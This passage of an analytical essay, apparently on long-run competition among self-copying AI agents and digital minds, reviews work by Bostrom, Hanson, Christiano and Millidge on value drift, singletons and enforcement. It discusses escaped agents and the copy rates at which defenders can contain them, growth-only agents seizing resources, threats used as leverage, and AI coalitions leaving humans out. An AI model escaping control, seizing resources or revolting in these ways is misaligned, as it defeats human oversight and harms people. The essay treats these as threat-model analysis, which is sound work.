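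These rules would make it harder for agents to escape and easier for investigators to trace a harmful agent to its source, but they would do less to protect the sharers. The company's agents neither copy themselves nor reach the outside world, so the cluster could meet all of the rules' conditions while grabbers took it over. To detect this, an assessor would also have to measure how the agents' dispositions change from one round of copying to the next.

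Most of the proposed conditions are prohibitions, although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, which could be based on fitness. If an escaped agent makes one copy every ten days on average and defenders shut it down after five days, it leaves an average of 0.5 copies and its lineage will die out. If they need 20 days, it leaves an average of two and its lineage will probably spread. Researchers could estimate both times on an isolated network, but they would have to repeat the test whenever the agents or the defences improved.

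## Can peaceful values survive long-run competition?

Defenders can end an outbreak by shutting down escaped agents faster than they copy themselves. But competition between digital minds might go on for thousands of generations, with nobody able to stop it. Agents could then fall behind, even without theft or fighting, because they use some of their resources for things they enjoy or believe to be good instead of making more copies.

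### Two ways to lose what people value

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two such futures, both of which begin with uploaded minds that can copy themselves. In the first, engineers learn to split minds into modules, such as arithmetic and language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that rents a first-rate arithmetic module does its accounts more cheaply than one that works out the sums itself. Soon uploads rent modules to put their thoughts into words and even to make their personal decisions. More efficient competitors displace the uploads that still do everything themselves. The resulting society could be rich and inventive but contain no conscious beings, so nobody would benefit from its wealth.

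In the second future, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worthwhile. Love, humour and games helped human ancestors survive and have children, but among copied minds, the fittest worker might do only dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. For example, modules may work well only when tailored to one another, in which case the most efficient minds might still resemble human ones. He argues against the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has done so until now.

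Art and parties might survive if they advertised abilities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does, but Bostrom is sceptical. Many such displays attract mates, which copied minds don't need. An auditor could also inspect a mind and certify its abilities using fewer resources. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

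Agents that value leisure or art need not die out. If the law protects their property, they may keep everything they own while their share of the world's resources shrinks towards zero. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because more efficient agents would use up space and matter that could have served better purposes. But the loss is much milder for anyone who mainly wants peaceful agents to continue to exist.

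### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent this

One remedy is to stop ruthlessly efficient agents from appearing. Error correction can prevent copying mistakes, but agents also change when they learn, gain new abilities or combine modules in new ways. Some people today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and the first uploads would probably include a few of them.

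Bostrom therefore prefers to change which agents leave the most copies. Suppose an agent that never stops working earns 12 a week, one that keeps some leisure earns 10, and the two types are equally common. A tax of 1 on each nonstop worker, paid to an agent with leisure, leaves both with 11, so neither type grows faster than the other. This costs society less than banning nonstop work, because it keeps the extra output.

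He gives three reasons why a free market would not protect leisure without such a policy. Powerful agents might steal from the others or influence the law in their own favour. The values of the agents that enjoy leisure might also change over time. And even if a million people want such agents to exist in the distant future, each can leave it to the others to pay for it.

If only one country imposes the tax, selection acts between countries instead of within them. Countries that protect leisure grow more slowly than those that aim only for output, so they must give up the policy or become insignificant. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could control evolution in the long run.

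### The race for unclaimed resources

Competition can be especially wasteful when resources belong to whoever reaches them first. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models settlers spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards unclaimed stars. Nobody enforces property rights over those stars, so the first seed to arrive gets each one.

Suppose each colony at the frontier founds two new ones on average. A lineage could put the resources for one of them into faster travel and still maintain its numbers. It would then pull ahead and reach every new star first. Selection for speed continues until, on average, only one of all the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony.

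In the model, no settler has to prefer this way of life at the start, as long as settlers differ enough in their values, colonies can act on those values, and the expansion lasts long enough. Hanson suggests that a similar process may occur when companies move into new areas of product design. Hanson (2008) added that the kinds of "personalities" that prevail among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

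### Compete now, spend later

Bostrom's agents with leisure and Hanson's slower settlers lose because they devote time or resources to their values during the race. A patient agent could instead do whatever its most ruthless rival does until the race is over, and only then use what it has won for what it values. The instructions for what to do afterwards take up very little memory. If carrying them slowed a spacecraft by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light year over ten billion light years.

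Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses a general form of this reply. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible.

Christiano begins with a world in which AI systems that don't share human aims control 1% of all resources and people control 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so people would keep their 99%.

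A small example shows how much timing matters. Two agents start with equal resources. The first puts everything into growth and doubles its resources again and again. The second diverts 1% of its growth rate to things it values, so it completes 99 doublings in the time its rival completes 100. After the rival has doubled n times, the second agent's share of their combined resources is

1 / (1 + 2^(0.01n))

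A third agent, which defers all its spending, grows as fast as the rival and would keep half.

| Rival's doublings | Share of an agent that diverts 1% | Share of an agent that defers spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 50% |
| 100 | 33% | 50% |
| 166 | 24% | 50% |
| 500 | 3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

Yudkowsky's self-copying machines would use up Earth's atoms after about 166 doublings. If competition ended there, an agent that diverted 1% of its resources from copying throughout would still have almost a quarter of the total. Diverting that little would ruin the agent only if selection continued for much longer, as it can on a full cluster, where new copies keep replacing old ones.

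Deferring has a weakness too, because the agent needs a safe time to start spending. Settlers who can hold on to their stars can start once no unclaimed stars are within anyone's reach. But the company with the sharers and grabbers reallocates its 100 places every week according to earnings. An agent that starts spending in any week loses places the next, so it may have to defer forever.

The reply also gives more reason to expect peaceful goals to survive than peaceful behaviour. A sharer that copies the grabbers' strategy can keep its wish for a peaceful world and plan to share again once the competition is over, but in the meantime it seizes its neighbours' slots.

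### When copying the rival doesn't work

Some contests destroy much of what both sides want. Suppose two agents each hold 100 units of resources, and each uses 30 on weapons to deter the other. Copying the rival's strategy keeps the two sides equal, but each has only 70 units left for its aims. Both would gain from a treaty they could verify and enforce, even if one wants to create happy lives and the other wants to make paper clips.

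A rival that wants growth for its own sake gains nothing from a treaty to slow down. Suppose an agent can burn all the fuel in a star system to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wants paper clips and one that wants happy lives would both rather save most of the fuel for later, so they could agree to slow down. An agent that wants only growth has no later use for the fuel, so it would refuse. To keep up with it, the other two would have to burn the fuel they wanted to save.

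Agents like this could arise gradually, without anyone designing them. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and an agent that starts to want resources for their own sake may grow slightly faster than one that wants them for something else. Selection would then favour the change.

Good values can also be a disadvantage against less extreme rivals. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that depends on lying or stealing. If the most competitive way to run a workforce makes its members suffer, an agent that cares about suffering loses something by using that method, even if it wins. Agents that don't stop to check whether they are making a moral mistake may also get ahead of those that do.

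An agent that cares about people is also vulnerable to threats against them. If it would rather give up 3 units than see people harmed, a rival can demand 3 units by threatening to harm them. This kind of threat doesn't work on an agent that cares about nobody. A firm policy of never giving in removes the reason to make threats, but only if rivals believe it, and some may test it first.

### Does defence beat attack?

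How much these disadvantages matter depends partly on how easily an agent can protect what it has. Suppose an attacker has to spend 20 units to overcome each unit of defence. An owner can then protect a place worth 100 by spending 5 on defence, since an attacker would have to spend 100 to take it. That leaves 95 for whatever the owner values. If one unit of attack is instead enough to overcome one unit of defence, the owner has to spend nearly everything on defence.

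Strong defence would also weaken the case for a singleton. If nobody could profitably conquer a peaceful country, it could tax nonstop work, grow slowly and keep its territory indefinitely. Its share of the world would shrink as others expanded into unclaimed areas, but it would survive. Hanson's model of space settlement similarly assumes that whoever lands first keeps the star.

Distance favours defenders in space, because an attacker must send its forces a very long way while a defender can build locally. But the most efficient structures may be huge and unable to dodge, which makes them easy targets. Some attackers may also want only to destroy, and a defence that makes conquest unprofitable doesn't stop them.

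Defenders may fare worse on computer networks, where distance offers little protection and attacking a flaw shared by exact copies takes less effort per victim the more copies there are. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage among highly capable agents, and the answer could change each time someone discovered a new kind of attack.

### Could competition create good values?

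In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) argues that competition can produce cooperative values. A group that works together can overpower individuals who fight one another. Anger at cheats helps a group punish them, and affection helps friends support each other through hard times. Rules such as the ban on stealing summarize what usually happens to people who steal. On this view, kindness and justice exist because they helped groups succeed.

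Millidge also doubts that fierce competition would leave only one type of agent. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It also occurs in the Hawk–Dove game, where Hawks do best when they are rare.

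According to Millidge, human-like values depend on several conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- Both sides can gain from dealing with each other.
- Agents remember past behaviour, meet repeatedly and can communicate well.
- Agents can't calculate the best moment to cheat in every case, so they rely on general rules.

AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could remember a betrayal for decades, exchange information much faster and perhaps read each other's internal states. But better monitoring could also make some values unnecessary, since agents have little need to value honesty where nobody can lie. And agents that could always calculate the best time to cheat would not need a rule against cheating, though they might find that cheating never benefited them.

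Equal power is the condition that matters most for people. Suppose three AI systems control 40%, 35% and 24% of all military and economic power, people control the last 1%, and any coalition with more than half can impose its will. Any two of the AI systems can form a winning coalition, so the weakest is as useful an ally as the strongest. People can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so no AI system needs their support. The three could develop trust, fairness and a strong sense of honour among themselves and still leave people out.

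Readers of the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* raised this objection. One compared the AI systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but said a world of only corporations would be dead. Another pointed to how people treat other species. A third distinguished caring about a friend from finding the friendship useful, since an agent that only finds it useful will betray its friend once circumstances change, however long they have worked together.

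Human evolution doesn't show how often competition produces values, because only creatures with values can ask where values come from. Bostrom similarly points out that intelligent observers will always find that their own evolution produced intelligent observers, even if life on 99.9% of inhabited planets died out before intelligence evolved. This weakens the example given by one participant, who accepted that competition does not always produce goodness but cited human evolution to argue that it can.

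Millidge still has a good argument against assuming that selection must destroy everything except the urge to grow, and his conditions are specific enough to test on groups of agents. But those conditions favour cooperation between agents that need each other, and such agents may not be peaceful towards weaker ones.

### Drift when selection is weak

Relaxing competition does not guarantee good values either, because a culture's norms can drift when selection is weak. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that human cultures are already drifting. According to Hanson, they now change faster from within, face less selection and differ less from one another than they did centuries ago. He thinks falling birth rates are one result, and that a shrinking population will eventually bring innovation almost to a halt.

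Digital minds could inherit the same problem from human culture. Free copying would expose them to much stronger selection, but if people control them tightly, they can't form separate cultures with their own norms, so selection would have little variation to act on. Hanson expects drift to continue in that case, at least until the minds revolt, and considers this a neglected drawback of efforts to make AI safe.

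Small random changes in a culture's values can add up to a large shift unless something corrects them. Suppose a culture's position on some value moves one point up or down at random each generation. After 100 generations, it will typically be about 10 points from where it started, and after 10,000 generations about 100 points. If something removes a tenth of the accumulated change each generation, the typical distance never rises much above 2.3 points.

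Selection can provide this correction, but it pulls a culture towards whatever helps the culture spread, which may not be good. Hanson complains that norms are becoming less adaptive, while Bostrom fears that they will become too well adapted. Someone could agree with both and want a correction towards chosen values instead of growth.

Bostrom suggests a safeguard that only digital minds could use. Before an upload changes itself, it makes a copy and gives the copy authority to reverse the change within a set time. If the new version has lost values the old one would have wanted to keep, the copy restores the old version. This protects against sudden changes better than slow ones. If each version approves a one-point change, a hundred approved changes can add up to a hundred points, unless the copies compare each new version with the original.

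### One enforcer or many?

Preventing ruthless competition requires someone to enforce limits on it. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a world government, but also a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that can ensure its own enforcement and survival. An agreement among many independent powers can therefore count as a singleton if it is strong enough. The practical question is whether one body should hold the power of enforcement or many should share it.

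An alliance could form during a war. Agents that value leisure might join the winning side, and they would be safe afterwards if minds could bind themselves permanently to their allies. Bostrom thinks forming the alliance without the war would be less wasteful and less risky.

When more powers share enforcement, there are more parties that might cheat. Suppose ten powers agree never to create growth-only agents, and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking the agreement in any year. The chance that at least one breaks it is almost 10% a year, and slightly more than 50% over seven years.

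But an agreement can survive a breach if the other parties act in time. Suppose the forbidden agents start as one in a million and double every week relative to the rest. They will equal everyone else in number after about 20 weeks. Inspectors who check every four weeks will find them while they are still rarer than one in 60,000, but an annual inspection would come too late. If the agents double every hour, they will need less than a day. Fast copying therefore makes agreements much harder to enforce, even among powers that want to keep them.

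A single enforcer can respond without negotiating and may fail less often than a system of many enforcers, but nobody outside it can correct its mistakes, so a failure may be irreversible. As an illustration, if it had a 1% chance each year of becoming oppressive, it would more likely than not do so within 69 years. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. It could also hold back discovery or impose one way of life on everyone.

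Shared power may also turn into a singleton over time. Millidge expects that agents able to merge could form ever larger minds, and that a singleton, once formed, will be permanent. He is less worried about one that forms by consent, because agents have a reason to join only if the combined mind keeps some of what they value. Stronger agents would still get more from the bargain. One reader of his talk described an agent with 1% of the bargaining power joining a much larger mind, which would then give 1% of its concern to that agent's goal.

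Either kind of enforcer could limit itself to a few rules. Bostrom imagines a singleton that barely affects its inhabitants' lives and intervenes only when a development threatens its constitution. One such rule might be a ban on growth-only agents, but it would be difficult to apply. A patient agent that intends to stop growing one day behaves, until then, exactly like one that never will, so inspectors would have to examine agents' goals as well as their conduct.
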